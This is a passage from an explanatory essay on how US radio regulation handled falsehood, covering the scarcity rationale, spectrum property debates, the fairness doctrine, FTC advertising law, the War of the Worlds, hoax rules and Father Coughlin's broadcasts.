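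NBC and CBS sued, arguing among other things that the rules violated their freedom of speech. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone, so someone had to choose among applicants. Checking their engineering would not be enough, since two applicants for the same frequency might both be competent. Congress had therefore given the commission "the burden of determining the composition of" radio traffic, and the commission could choose applicants by judging who would serve listeners better. On free speech, Frankfurter wrote that "unlike other modes of expression, radio inherently is not available to all", and that refusing a license on public interest grounds did not deny anyone's constitutional rights.

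He added that Congress had not authorised the commission to choose applicants for their political, economic or social views, and that if it had, the case would be "wholly different". The Court did not have to decide that question, and the remark did not help Shuler, whose appeal it had declined to hear ten years earlier. Two of the seven justices who took part dissented. One of them, Justice Frank Murphy, accepted that the government had to ration frequencies but found no clause in the Act that let the commission govern the networks. He also warned that events in Europe showed how easily radio could become a weapon of "authority and misrepresentation".

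In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) the Court went further and upheld FCC rules that required a station to give reply time to people attacked on its programmes. Scarcity had justified choosing who could speak in 1943, and now it also justified making those speakers carry other people's speech. The Court imagined 100 people applying for licences when only ten frequencies were available. It reasoned that because most of them had to go without, those who got a licence had no right to "snuff out the free speech of others".

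The example mixes two kinds of scarcity. The ten frequencies are a physical limit, but the number of applicants depends on licences being free. If the government had charged enough, only ten applicants would have remained. Congress treated the shortage as essential to its rules. A Senate committee reported in 1959 that, if frequencies were not limited, it would not hesitate to drop the law that made stations treat rival candidates equally.

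### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in a 1959 article on the FCC. He pointed out that almost every resource is scarce, and that Americans normally let prices decide who gets it. He thought interference was an ordinary problem too. If one person tried to grow wheat on a field while another parked cars there, the result would be much the same, and the usual remedy is to give somebody the exclusive right to the field. Frequencies could likewise be bought and sold, and their owners could keep others from using them. Coase compared the FCC to a federal commission that picked who could publish a newspaper in each town, which he said Americans would reject at once.

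Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) write in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that governments limit conflicts over the airwaves by restricting what people may do, while owners do so through prices. Communications experts mocked Coase's proposal to auction frequencies, broadcasters opposed it, and the FCC did not hold its first licence auction until July 1994.

Coase was right that a shortage alone does not call for a commission. But his remedy, selling rights to frequencies, solves interference and allocation without preventing false broadcasts. Brinkley made enough money from druggists and patients that he could probably have outbid most of his neighbours for a frequency.

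Coase thought lawmakers had misunderstood the economics. Thomas Hazlett, an economist who once worked at the FCC, replied in 1990 that they had understood it. In his account, priority in use already governed the airwaves, so whoever had used a frequency first had the better claim to it. His *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* (1998) describes this as the rule of the 1920s market. The Hoover Institution's summary of his later book adds that the Commerce Department had worked out how to recognise such rights.

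After two court defeats, Hoover stopped trying to police frequencies in July 1926, and almost 200 new stations went on the air by the following February. Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the confusion grow to push Congress into acting. Meanwhile, an Illinois court found a remedy without any new law. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, the judge ordered a newcomer that had moved too close to an established station's frequency to stay at least 50 kilohertz away.

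Hazlett argues that Congress passed the Radio Act to stop the spread of this rule, which let a broadcaster claim an empty frequency by using it. In his account, established broadcasters accepted a vague duty to serve the public in return for protection from newcomers, and politicians gained influence over a powerful medium. He repeated the claim at a June 2026 panel, where the media historian Michael Socolow said that the process was more contentious than people often suggest (Broadband Breakfast, *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting*, 2026).

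The timing is a problem for Hazlett's argument, because Senator Robert Howell was already pressing for a bill to deny private claims to the airwaves in January 1926, months before the Illinois ruling. He wanted to force such claims into the open "now, and not 25 years from now". Moss and Fein note a similar objection from the economist Charlotte Twight, that Congress was moving towards a law well before the ruling. The historian Hugh Aitken gives Hazlett more support, since people in the industry widely discussed the decision and it could have become a precedent, but he concedes that one state court's ruling is a weak basis for the argument.

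The historian Richard John (2025) replies that established broadcasters were only one of many groups that wanted regulation. He cites research by David Moss and Jonathan Decker on radio manufacturers, who wanted a fixed band because customers' sets would become obsolete if stations could move to frequencies the sets couldn't receive. This weakens the idea that licensing was a private bargain, because a company selling receivers has little reason to want fewer programmes. John also points out that the FCC made NBC sell its second network, which became ABC. An agency under the industry's control would be unlikely to do that, but the sale happened in the 1940s and is weak evidence about why Congress acted in 1927.

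John says Coase believed broadcasters had "captured", or gained control of, their regulator. Carpenter and Moss dispute this in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which includes Moss and Decker's study. They say Coase never made this claim but followers such as Hazlett did, sometimes on thin historical evidence.

Moss and Fein find a different motive in the debates. They think lawmakers knew that owners and courts could sort out interference, but feared that a few rich buyers would then control what Americans heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, rivals could start new ones, but if it bought all the radio stations, nobody could start more. Moss and Fein compare a market in frequencies to a market in votes, which would also remove any shortage but which few people would want. They note that the 1927 Act barred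 foreigners from holding licences, which worked against station owners by reducing the number of possible buyers.

Speeches are imperfect evidence of motive, as Moss and Fein admit, and the outcome suited the big commercial broadcasters better than it suited Johnson. Eleven years after the Act, stations tied to three network companies had nearly all the night-time power. Still, the ban on foreign owners and the early date of Howell's bill make it hard to believe that the Act's only purpose was to protect established stations. Hazlett and his critics largely agree that lawmakers had a workable alternative to licensing and turned it down, which matters more for the comparison with AI. The Navy had argued for a third option, a government monopoly under its own control, according to Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023). Scarcity gave Congress a reason to control radio and later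 gave the courts a reason to allow it, but it did not force Congress to choose a commission with renewable licences.

### What the regulator gained

Under this system, officials who wanted to deal with a broadcaster spreading falsehoods had few broadcasters to oversee, knew who and where each one was, and controlled the license he needed, which could expire.

Physics partly explains why there were few broadcasters. Even with careful sharing, a big city such as Los Angeles had about nineteen stations and the whole country had around 600, so a small commission could keep a file on every one. The exact number depended on legal decisions. General Order 40 could have made room for many more 100-watt stations by giving up some clear channels, and Congress could have widened the band.

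Broadcasters were easy to identify mainly because of how radio works. A station must transmit a signal to be heard, and it must stay on the same frequency so that listeners can find it again. An engineer with a rotating aerial can locate the transmitter by taking its bearing from two places. Licensed stations also had a reason to report illegal transmitters, which could interfere with their signals. The law helped identify who was behind a station, because the Communications Act required license applicants to give details of their citizenship, character, finances, ownership and plans for the station.

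A powerful station is hard to move because it needs a tall mast and a heavy supply of electricity, but small stations could and did travel. The commission licensed portable stations in its first year, then abolished them with General Order 30 in May 1928. Neither the equipment nor the law could keep a station inside the United States. The long range of radio at night, which made it so hard for stations to share American channels, also let Brinkley reach American homes from Mexico.

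Permission to broadcast expired only because the law required it. To prevent interference, somebody must decide who uses which frequency, but that decision can be permanent. In 1926 the Illinois judge decided in favour of the station that was there first, with no end date. Congress instead allowed people the use of a channel "but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods, under the 1934 Act. If Congress had left the matter to courts like the one in Illinois, Brinkley might have held his frequency as a farmer holds his land. Kansas could still have taken away his medical licence, and patients could still have sued him, but nobody could have made him reapply for the frequency.

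## Rules about what stations could say

Brinkley and Shuler lost their licences under a general test, the public interest. Congress and the commission also made specific rules about programmes, despite the ban on censorship. A separate agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), policed the advertisements. Few of these rules concerned whether a broadcast was true.

### Equal time for candidates

Section 18 of the Radio Act of 1927 required a station that let one candidate for public office broadcast to give "equal opportunities" to every other candidate for the same office. A station could refuse them all, but if it sold time to one, it had to sell time to the others on the same terms. Congress told the commission to work out the details. Eleven years later, in July 1938, Heinl Radio Business Letter (1938) reported that the FCC would announce its rules shortly.

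The same section barred stations from censoring what a candidate said, even if it was false. In 1956 A. C. Townley, who was running for the Senate in North Dakota, used his time on the Fargo station WDAY to accuse the Farmers Union of plotting to set up a Communist soviet in the state. The Farmers Union sued the station, but in 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that WDAY could not be liable for words that the law had forbidden it to cut. Anyone defamed in this way could sue only the candidate.

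Congress exempted news programmes from the equal-time rule in 1959 and suspended it for the 1960 presidential race so that Kennedy and Nixon could debate without the minor candidates. The rule remains in the Communications Act.

### From a ban on editorials to a duty of balance

In January 1941 the FCC told station owners to keep their own opinions off the air. The decision, which Kahn (1978) reprints in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, concerned WAAB in Boston. From early 1937 to September 1938 the station had broadcast editorials that backed candidates and took sides in public controversies. A former employee of the station's owner complained about the editorials, and the Mayflower Broadcasting Corporation, which he partly owned, applied for WAAB's frequency.

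The FCC turned Mayflower down because it was short of money and had misrepresented facts in its application. But the commissioners also reviewed the editorials and concluded that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate". They renewed WAAB's licence after its owner swore that the editorials had stopped.

The commissioners did not ask whether any editorial was false, and the new rule banned accurate ones too. The only false statements held against anyone in the case were in Mayflower's paperwork. Nobody challenged the ban in court. Kahn explains that WAAB had little to appeal because it had won its renewal, and that few stations wanted to broadcast editorials anyway.

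In June 1949 the FCC reversed itself and allowed stations to air editorials, subject to two duties that became known as the fairness doctrine. A station had to cover controversial issues that mattered to its community and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on them (Hazlett and Sosa 1998, *"Chilling" the Internet?*). Anyone who thought a station had failed could complain to the FCC, which asked the station to respond. The FCC could order the station to give the other side free time, and it could also refuse to renew the licence. In the 1960s it added the reply rules at issue in *Red Lion*, for people attacked on the air and for candidates whom a station had opposed.

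Under the fairness doctrine, a station could owe time to someone who disputed a claim it had broadcast, even if the claim was true. If the claim was false, the station could satisfy the doctrine by broadcasting someone who denied it. The FCC therefore didn't have to decide which political claims were true, and section 29 of the Radio Act and its successor gave it good reason to avoid doing so. But a reply corrected a falsehood only if the people who had heard the false claim also heard the reply and believed it.

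Cigarettes may be the best example of the fairness doctrine countering a misleading message. In 1967 the FCC told the New York television station WCBS that, because it carried cigarette advertisements, it must also give significant time to the case against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell in 1968, 1969 and 1970, while stations ran both kinds of message. It rose slightly after 1971, when Congress banned cigarette advertising on the air and most of the warnings stopped too. Taxes and public knowledge of the risks also changed in those years, so the warnings may explain only part of the decline. In this case the FCC could also rely on the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which made it fairly easy to tell which side was right.

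### Did the fairness doctrine change what people heard?

Critics of the Fairness Doctrine argued that it made stations avoid controversy. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, call the prospect of free reply time a tax on controversial speech. In one California campaign over a recycling law, the law's supporters wired 500 stations to demand twice as much free time as the drinks industry was buying for its advertisements. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the industry's advertisements. The television newsman Dan Rather told the FCC that journalists at a Houston radio station where he had once worked worried about how the agency would react to their reports, while journalists at the newspaper that owned the station did not.

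In 1985 the FCC accepted this argument, relying mainly on testimony from broadcasters, who had an interest in the outcome. According to the Pew Research Center, the agency also reasoned that cable television had eased the scarcity of channels. Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law in June 1987, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC repealed the doctrine on 4 August. An appeals court upheld the repeal in 1989 without ruling on whether the doctrine was constitutional (Magarian, 2012). The rules on personal attacks and political editorials lasted until 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to abolish them.

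News and talk programming did grow, mostly on AM radio. Hazlett and Sosa counted stations by format, using an industry yearbook that lists any format a station broadcasts for more than twenty hours a week. News, talk and public affairs made up 4.29 per cent of AM formats in 1975 and 27.60 per cent in 1995, and nearly 21 points of that 23-point rise came after 1987. On FM the share rose from 4.64 to 7.39 per cent between 1975 and 1995. The FCC had already dropped several other programming requirements in 1981, including a guideline that AM stations devote 8 per cent of their time to something other than entertainment, but this made little difference to the amount of news and talk.

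The doctrine's repeal probably explains some of the AM increase, but AM stations had other reasons to switch. FM had better sound and had overtaken AM in listening by 1979, and the number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995. AM music stations were losing listeners and needed something else to broadcast. Satellites had also made it cheap to send one programme to hundreds of stations. Hazlett and Sosa count a carefully checked news bulletin and a host who made things up as the same format, so their figures don't show whether listeners were better informed.

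The new programmes were mostly talk shows, and most of those were conservative. Pienkny (2025), in *From the Dial to the Aisle*, counts 127 talk stations at the time of repeal and 633 ten years later. Rush Limbaugh, whose show went national in August 1988, had more than 17 million weekly listeners by 1993.

Pienkny predicts how much talk radio would grow in each radio market from its share of listening there in 1980. He uses predicted growth because the places where talk radio caught on may have been turning conservative already. Where the 1980 share was small, talk had more room to grow, and each extra point in 1980 went with about half a point less growth by 1995. He then compares how votes changed in 576 counties that hold two-thirds of the American population. Before 1987, votes in counties with high and low predicted growth moved together. Afterwards, the quarter of counties with the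 highest predicted growth moved towards the Republicans, relative to the lowest quarter, by 4.1 points in presidential elections, 3.9 in Senate elections and 5.8 in House elections.

The presidential result is the strongest. The effect appears by 1992, and a similar test on three music formats shows no effect. The House estimates are noisy, and only the 2002 election shows a statistically significant effect on its own. Turnout hardly changed, which suggests that talk radio persuaded voters rather than bringing new ones to the polls.

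Pienkny also finds about 2.8 more deaths per 100,000 people from suicide, drugs and alcohol in the most exposed counties, a rise of roughly 12 per cent. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring harm. He argues that talk radio made listeners distrust medicine, but his evidence is a survey in which people who got their news from radio were warier of psychiatric drugs, and they may have been warier before they started listening.

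His design measures the effects of talk radio better than the effects of the repeal. The FCC repealed the doctrine everywhere on the same day, just as satellite distribution was getting cheaper, so comparing counties cannot show how much of talk radio's growth came from the repeal.

*Conservative Talk Radio and political persuasion in the US, 1950–1970* (Engist, Matzko and Merkus, 2024) offers a partial check from an earlier period. It studies three right-wing programmes that ran while the doctrine was in force, hosted by Carl McIntire, Clarence Manion and Billy James Hargis, the preacher whose attack on a journalist led to *Red Lion*. Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, says that each was on more than a hundred stations by the early 1960s. The study matches the programmes' station lists to House election results by county. Republican candidates gained almost two percentage points in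 counties where the shows were new, compared with counties without them, according to *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024), a summary by ICPSR, the archive that holds the election data. Votes did not shift noticeably before the shows arrived, which makes it less likely that stations picked up the programmes where opinion was already moving.

So a rule requiring balance did not stop one-sided programmes from shifting votes. It may have limited them, since according to the same study the Kennedy administration later used regulation to break up the hosts' business. The gains of nearly two points under the doctrine and about four to six points after it can't be compared directly, because the first comes from comparing counties with and without three particular shows, and the second from comparing counties with more and less predicted growth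 in a whole format.

Studies of particular broadcasters after repeal also find effects. McRae (2025), in *From the Pulpit to the Polls*, examines Salem, a Christian radio company that grew from 18 stations in 1994 to more than 100 by 2005. He uses hills that block radio signals to separate the effect of reception from Salem's choice of where to buy stations. Between 1992 and 1996, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised the Republican presidential vote by about 0.8 points. Amarasinghe and Raschky (2024) find that Donald Trump's vote was higher in counties more exposed to Limbaugh's show, and conclude that the show gave people's existing beliefs a common story without necessarily changing their views on policy.

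These studies all measure votes or programming, not whether what stations broadcast was true. A host can win votes with accurate reporting, fair argument or lies, and election returns can't show which the host used. Salem provides one documented case of falsehood. It was executive producer of the film *2000 Mules*, which made widely discredited claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and it stopped distributing the film in 2024 because of lawsuits, not because of any broadcasting rule.

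### False advertising

Congress founded the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. In 1934 the FTC began collecting the scripts of radio advertisements from networks and stations and checking them for false claims. It had no power over licences, but if it found a claim deceptive, it could negotiate with the advertiser or hold a hearing and order the advertiser to stop.

Under its original powers, the FTC could not stop an advertiser just for misleading customers. In 1931 the Supreme Court threw out an FTC order against the makers of Marmola, a slimming remedy that contained thyroid extract. The FTC had found that the company misled customers about the product's safety, but the Court also required evidence of harm to the company's competitors. An advertiser whose rivals were just as dishonest could therefore argue that it had taken no business from an honest company.

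Congress closed the gap in March 1938 with the Wheeler-Lea Act, which outlawed "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" whether or not they harmed a competitor. For food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, the Act counted an advertisement as false if it was misleading in a material respect, including by leaving out important facts such as the consequences of using the product. The FTC could ask a court to halt such an advertisement while the case went on. An advertiser that broke a final order faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation. Advertisers could go to prison for a false advertisement if they meant to deceive or if the product could injure people.

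This was the radio rule aimed most directly at falsehood. Unlike in licensing, the burden of proof was on the FTC and the penalty fell on the advertiser. A station was safe if it gave the FTC the advertiser's name and address. The FTC also had to decide whether a medicine worked, which the radio commission had avoided doing with Brinkley, and there were usually medical experts on both sides.

FTC enforcement could be slow. The agency issued a complaint in 1943 against the makers of Carter's Little Liver Pills, a laxative that did nothing for the liver, but did not get the word "liver" removed from the name until 1959. Advertisers who expected such cases may have toned down their claims in advance, but how many did is unknown.

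Criminal law covered the worst cases. Prosecutors could use the mail fraud statute against Baker because his patients sent letters and money by post. In 1952 Congress made it a federal crime to use radio or television to commit fraud. Like the rules on advertising, these laws applied to people who lied to get money.

### The War of the Worlds

In Welles's play, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938, bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey interrupted a programme of dance music. The play is a hard case for any rule about falsehood because Welles was not selling anything, running for office or trying to deceive anyone for long.

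The figure of a million frightened listeners comes from *The Invasion from Mars*, by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril (1940), which gives it as a minimum estimate and adds that several thousand of them ran into the streets, drove away or called the police. Cantril found that listeners who checked the story against an independent source, such as another station, were more likely to realise that it was fiction. Time's *Radio*, a review of the book, gave a much larger number, 1,200,000, for those who had run for the exits, watched the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly.

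The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue in Slate (2013) that there was almost no panic. A ratings company happened to telephone 5,000 households that night to ask what they were listening to. Only 2 per cent named Welles's play or something like it, and nobody said they were listening to the news. Most people listening to the radio at that hour had on a popular comedy show on NBC, and several CBS stations did not carry the play.

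Cantril used a different survey, taken six weeks later, after the newspapers had made the broadcast famous. He admitted that it put the audience at more than twice any other estimate, but defended it because it included homes without telephones and small towns that ratings companies missed. Pooley and Socolow's more serious objection is that he treated people who said they had been "frightened" or "excited" as having panicked, although suspense dramas frightened and excited people every week. His interviews were also a poor sample. Potter (2003), in *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"*, reports that Cantril chose 100 of his 135 interviewees because he knew that the broadcast had upset them.

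There is little evidence of injury. Cantril's own researchers asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record of a patient brought in because of the programme. Drawing on work by the historian A. Brad Schwartz and others, Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, estimate that fewer than 50 people fled outdoors. They blame newspapers for the legend of a mass panic, because radio was taking their advertising and the story made it look irresponsible. Schwartz doubts this motive because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity, according to The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*.

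Still, 2 per cent of 130 million people is about 2.6 million, so a great many people could have been briefly frightened. New York's police headquarters took more than 2,000 calls in about fifteen minutes. The city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, wrote to the FCC that the broadcast had crippled his police department's communications for about three hours. Cantril's figure of several thousand may therefore be roughly right if most of those people telephoned rather than ran through the streets.

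The FCC's response took eight days. On 31 October its chairman, Frank McNinch, asked CBS for the script and a recording. Another commissioner, T. A. M. Craven, warned the same day that the FCC must not censor, and that the public did not want a "spineless" radio. More than 600 people wrote to the FCC, and about 40 per cent of them supported the broadcast. On 7 November McNinch met the heads of the three networks. He had invited them in his own name so that the meeting would not be an official act of the commission.

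According to the FCC's press release, which Kahn reprints, the network heads agreed to use the words "flash" and "bulletin" with great discretion in drama, and never where they might cause general alarm. This was weaker than the promise to give up fictional news flashes that Slate describes. The head of the Mutual network could speak only for his own station, WOR. The FCC made no rule and punished nobody, and it barred the use of complaints about the programme in licence renewal hearings.

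McNinch could have been tougher. In a letter that month about a different complaint, quoted in the Heinl Report (1938), he repeated the reasoning used to remove Brinkley, that the FCC could not censor programmes but considered past ones when renewing licences. The networks knew this when they met him, so the meeting was not entirely voluntary.

### Hoaxes and distorted news

The FCC was stricter with a small station in Providence, Rhode Island, that broadcast its own version of *The War of the Worlds* on 30 October 1974. Listeners complained, and Kahn records that the FCC sanctioned the station because its announcements were not explicit enough, or not well enough timed, to prevent alarm.

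The FCC adopted a general rule against broadcast hoaxes only in 1992, after several stations had aired them. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, a presenter at KSHE in St Louis broadcast a fake warning of a nuclear attack, and the FCC fined the station's owner $25,000. On April Fools' Day 1992, a station in Norfolk, Virginia, told listeners that a park built on an old landfill was about to explode. For most hoaxes, the FCC had no penalty between a letter of reprimand and trying to revoke the station's licence. The new rule let it impose fines.

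The rule forbids a station to broadcast false information about a crime or catastrophe if the station knows the information is false, it is foreseeable that the broadcast will cause substantial public harm, and the broadcast directly causes such harm. The harm must begin immediately. It can be damage to property, public health or public safety, or the diversion of police and emergency services from their duties. If the broadcast carries a clear and reasonable disclaimer that the programme is fiction, the FCC presumes that the harm was not foreseeable.

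Under this rule CBS would have had a decent defence in 1938, because it told listeners four times during the broadcast that they were hearing a play. It did know that the story was false, and Trenton's jammed police lines might well count as substantial harm. The FCC would have had to decide whether four announcements were reasonable when, according to surveys that Potter cites, 40 to 50 per cent of the audience tuned in late.

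The rule punishes falsehood itself, but only a small part of it. It covers false claims about crimes or catastrophes, which leaves out false cures, smears and invented statistics. It also leaves out lies that do their damage over months, however serious the damage.

The FCC's policy against news distortion looks broader. It goes back to the 1949 report on editorials, which said a station would abuse its position if it slanted or distorted the news. The policy has never been a written regulation like the hoax rule. The commission developed it in decisions on individual complaints, beginning in earnest with the case of *Hunger in America*, a 1968 CBS television documentary. The film opened with a dying baby and said the cause was starvation, but the baby was premature and the evidence of malnutrition was poor. The FCC took no action in 1969 and said it was not "the national arbiter of the truth".

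A complaint succeeds only if it shows that the station meant to mislead. The evidence must come from outside the broadcast, such as a memo or testimony from an employee who was ordered to falsify a story. The station's owners or senior managers must have taken part or known, and the distortion must concern a significant event, not a minor detail. Mistakes, careless reporting and opinions do not count, and cable channels are exempt because they have no broadcast licence.

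A reporter sued a Fox station in Tampa, Florida, saying it had fired her for refusing to broadcast a false story and threatening to tell the FCC. A jury awarded her $425,000. In 2003 a Florida appeals court overturned the award because the state's law protected only employees who reported breaches of a "law, rule or regulation", and the FCC's policy against news distortion was none of these. Because violations of the policy are so hard to prove, the threat of enforcement has probably had more effect than enforcement itself, and politicians have an interest in making that threat.

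Content rules therefore helped against false advertising and fraud, and from 1992 against a few dangerous hoaxes. In each of these areas someone could check the claim, for example by testing a pill or finding out whether a landfill had exploded. Equal time, the ban on editorials and the fairness doctrine applied to true and false statements alike. Only the news distortion policy directly addressed political falsehood, and the FCC set the standard of proof so high that it seldom had to decide what was true.

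## Father Coughlin and the broadcasters' own code

Father Coughlin, a parish priest in Royal Oak, outside Detroit, had more regular listeners in the 1930s than any other speaker on American radio, and some of what he told them was plainly false. The FCC never tried to take him off the air, but station owners did, at first individually and then, from October 1939, under a rule their trade association had written. The rule concerned who paid for a broadcast, so a speaker could break it without saying anything false.

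### A network he paid for himself

Coughlin began giving religious talks on the Detroit station WJR in 1926, and CBS put him on its national network in 1930. By then he was talking mostly about the Depression, which he blamed on "banksters" and international financiers, a phrase many people took to mean Jews. CBS dropped him in 1931 when he refused to tone this down. Within the year he had built a chain of 26 stations from Maine to Colorado, according to Roy's *Competing Americas* (2020), a history thesis on listeners' letters to the FCC. He paid each station for its time. In the mid-1930s listeners sent him more than 10,000 letters a day, often with a small donation.

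The economist Tianyi Wang, in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), puts Father Coughlin's weekly audience at 30 million. The figure rests partly on an April 1938 Gallup poll in which 27.5 per cent of people said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election. That share comes to more than 30 million people only if children listened as much as adults did, and respondents were recalling their habits from eighteen months earlier. Coughlin's own newspaper, *Social Justice*, claimed 12 to 15 million in 1936, while the historian Alan Brinkley thought the peak might have reached 40 million.

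Coughlin first supported Franklin Roosevelt and coined the slogan "Roosevelt or ruin" in 1933. Wang classified every mention of the president in the transcripts. In 1933 about two-thirds were favourable and none were hostile, but in 1936 almost 80 per cent were hostile and none were favourable. By then Coughlin was calling Roosevelt "anti-God" and a tool of both bankers and communists, and he had helped found a third party to run against him.

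### What he did to Roosevelt's vote

Comparing places that could hear Coughlin with places that could not would be misleading, because his stations were mostly in large northern cities with many Catholics, where people may have voted differently anyway. Wang avoided this problem by using differences in reception caused by hills, as McRae did for Salem's stations. He listed the 33 stations that carried Coughlin in 1936 and used engineers' software to estimate how strong their signal was in each county outside the South, and how strong it would have been if the earth were smooth. Two counties equally far from a transmitter can receive it quite differently if a ridge blocks the signal to one of them, and the ridge has nothing to do with how people there felt about Roosevelt.

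Coughlin is also unlikely to have picked the stations to attack Roosevelt, since 25 of the 33 had already carried Coughlin in 1933. One station, WLW in Cincinnati, was broadcasting at 500,000 watts as part of a federal experiment, ten times the power of any other station in the network. The results hold when WLW is excluded.

Where Coughlin's radio signal was one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between counties), Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was 2.4 percentage points lower. About two of those points went to the Republican candidate. In the most Catholic quarter of counties, the loss was 3.4 points. The 2.4-point figure is the same in Wang's doctoral thesis, *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (2020), and in the online appendix to the published article.

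Wang then ran the same test on NBC and CBS stations that did not carry Coughlin, and found only small effects that could have been due to chance. Coughlin's 1936 signal also did not predict how counties had voted from 1920 to 1932. The result was weaker in two other checks. When Wang compared only neighbouring counties, the estimate fell to between 1.0 and 2.1 points, depending on how different he required their signals to be. With the South included, it was 1.4 points and not clearly different from zero.

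Wang also calculates that Coughlin persuaded about 28 per cent of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, but this estimate deserves less trust. It assumes that without Coughlin, Roosevelt would have won 70.7 per cent of the vote in these counties instead of 58.4, in a year when he carried 46 of the 48 states. Wang gets the 70.7 figure by giving every county the weakest signal in his sample, which is far weaker than the signal most of them received.

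Coughlin was off the air by the 1940 election, but his effect on voting persisted. A one standard deviation stronger signal in 1936 was associated with a loss of 3.0 points for Roosevelt in 1940 and 3.4 in 1944, and a smaller effect on the Democratic vote lasted through the 1960s. The war may account for some of the later losses, since Coughlin had spent his last years on the radio telling listeners to stay out of it.

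Coughlin's broadcasts of the late 1930s were more extreme. Wang used FBI records to find the 54 cities that in 1940 had a branch of the German-American Bund, the country's main pro-Nazi organisation. A city with a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1939 was about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch, or 10 to 12 points with the extra controls in the published appendix. This is a very large effect, because only about 6 per cent of the cities he compared had a branch. The same signal did not predict branches of an earlier pro-Nazi group in 1934, but so few cities had one that the test could easily have missed a link. People in counties with a stronger 1939 signal also bought 17 per cent less in war bonds per head in 1944.

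All these figures measure the overall influence of Coughlin's broadcasts, not the separate effect of his false claims. His 1936 talks mixed opinion, insults and false claims, and nobody can tell from county votes which of them changed people's minds.

### Letters to the FCC

On 20 November 1938, less than two weeks after the Nazi attacks on German Jews known as Kristallnacht, Coughlin told his listeners that Nazism was a defence against communism and that Jews were to blame for communism. This time he made claims that people could check, saying that 56 of the 59 members of the Soviet Communist Party's central committee were Jews and that the other three had Jewish wives. His sources were Nazi, and an investigative reporter found that parts of the speech matched German propaganda almost word for word.

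Donald Flamm, head of the New York station WMCA, read the speech before broadcasting it. Afterwards, an announcer told listeners that "Father Coughlin has uttered certain mistakes of fact". WMCA then asked to see future scripts in advance, Coughlin refused, and the station dropped him. WDAS in Philadelphia took similar action. In mid-December thousands of people picketed WMCA, some shouting "Heil Hitler".

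The National Archives holds five letters to the FCC about Coughlin from 1937 and 963 from 1938. Roy read a sample of 318 from 1938, and 115 of them mentioned WMCA. Opponents asked the commission to ban Coughlin, and supporters asked it to revoke WMCA's licence or make stations carry him. In December 1938 the newspaper columnist Dorothy Thompson went further, asking the chairman, Frank McNinch, in an open letter to investigate whether what Coughlin said was true. She pointed out that the FCC had taken notice of the words "damn" and "hell" on the air.

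The FCC mostly replied with form letters. One woman wrote back that the commission had only acknowledged her question and "did not ANSWER it".

The ban on censorship had not protected Brinkley or Shuler from the old Federal Radio Commission, which considered past programmes when a licence came up for renewal. The FCC was under the same ban and did the same, but using that power against Coughlin would have been much harder. Brinkley and Shuler had each controlled a single station, while Coughlin rented time once a week on some forty, so the FCC would have had to threaten forty owners over a small part of what each broadcast. It would also have had to decide whether a priest's political claims were true, with millions of his followers watching.

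### A rule about money

The National Association of Broadcasters, whose members owned just over half of the country's stations, adopted a new code on 11 July 1939. The American Historical Association reported in 1946 that most of the argument about the code was over controversial subjects. The version that the National Association of Broadcasters (1939) published required stations to provide free time for public controversies, divided fairly among the sides, and barred them from selling time for such discussion. The broadcasters' main reason for the ban was that paid discussion would leave a powerful public forum in the hands of whoever had the most money.

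Candidates could still buy time during election campaigns, as could either side of a ballot measure. The code barred members from carrying attacks on anyone's race or religion, advertisements for cures, or advertising claims they knew to be false. News had to be fair and accurate and could not take sides, because "the number of broadcasting channels is limited". Broadcasters were applying the scarcity argument to themselves four years before the Supreme Court used it against the networks.

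The ban on selling time was the rule that mattered for Coughlin, because he bought his airtime. *Ban on Coughlin Under Code Indicated*, an article in the trade magazine Broadcasting, explained on 1 October that he could have bought time for purely theological talks. But his agent offered stations another year of broadcasts in the form of a "neutrality sermon" while Congress was debating whether to lift the ban on selling arms to countries at war. The series cost about $6,600 a week in airtime and telephone lines.

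The association's compliance committee met in Washington on 2 and 3 October and ruled that members could not sell him time. Broadcasting (1939) reported that four stations, in Syracuse, Rochester, Worcester and Columbus, were understood to have dropped him by mid-October. In Worcester a rival station picked him up at once. Other stations planned to keep broadcasting him, including WJR, WGAR in Cleveland, WEW in St Louis and stations in Pittsburgh and Newark. John Shepard, who ran the Colonial Network in New England, said he intended to keep the series until October 1940 because most of the other stations had already committed themselves.

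John Patt, an executive of WJR and WGAR, sent the committee a telegram calling the rule "the first shackle on freedom of speech on the radio". He argued that it would drive commentators off sponsored programmes and leave them with hours when few people listened. He said his own stations already sold time to both sides.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which usually opposed restrictions on speech, supported the code because speakers with no money would now have the same chance as those with plenty. It also thought WJR had no right to complain. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the station had recently refused to let Walton Cole, a Unitarian minister, use its facilities to answer Coughlin. But at least 15 of Coughlin's 44 stations, including WJR, agreed to carry a reply on 15 October, after a committee that wanted to lift the arms embargo cited the new code and asked for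 free time immediately after his broadcast.

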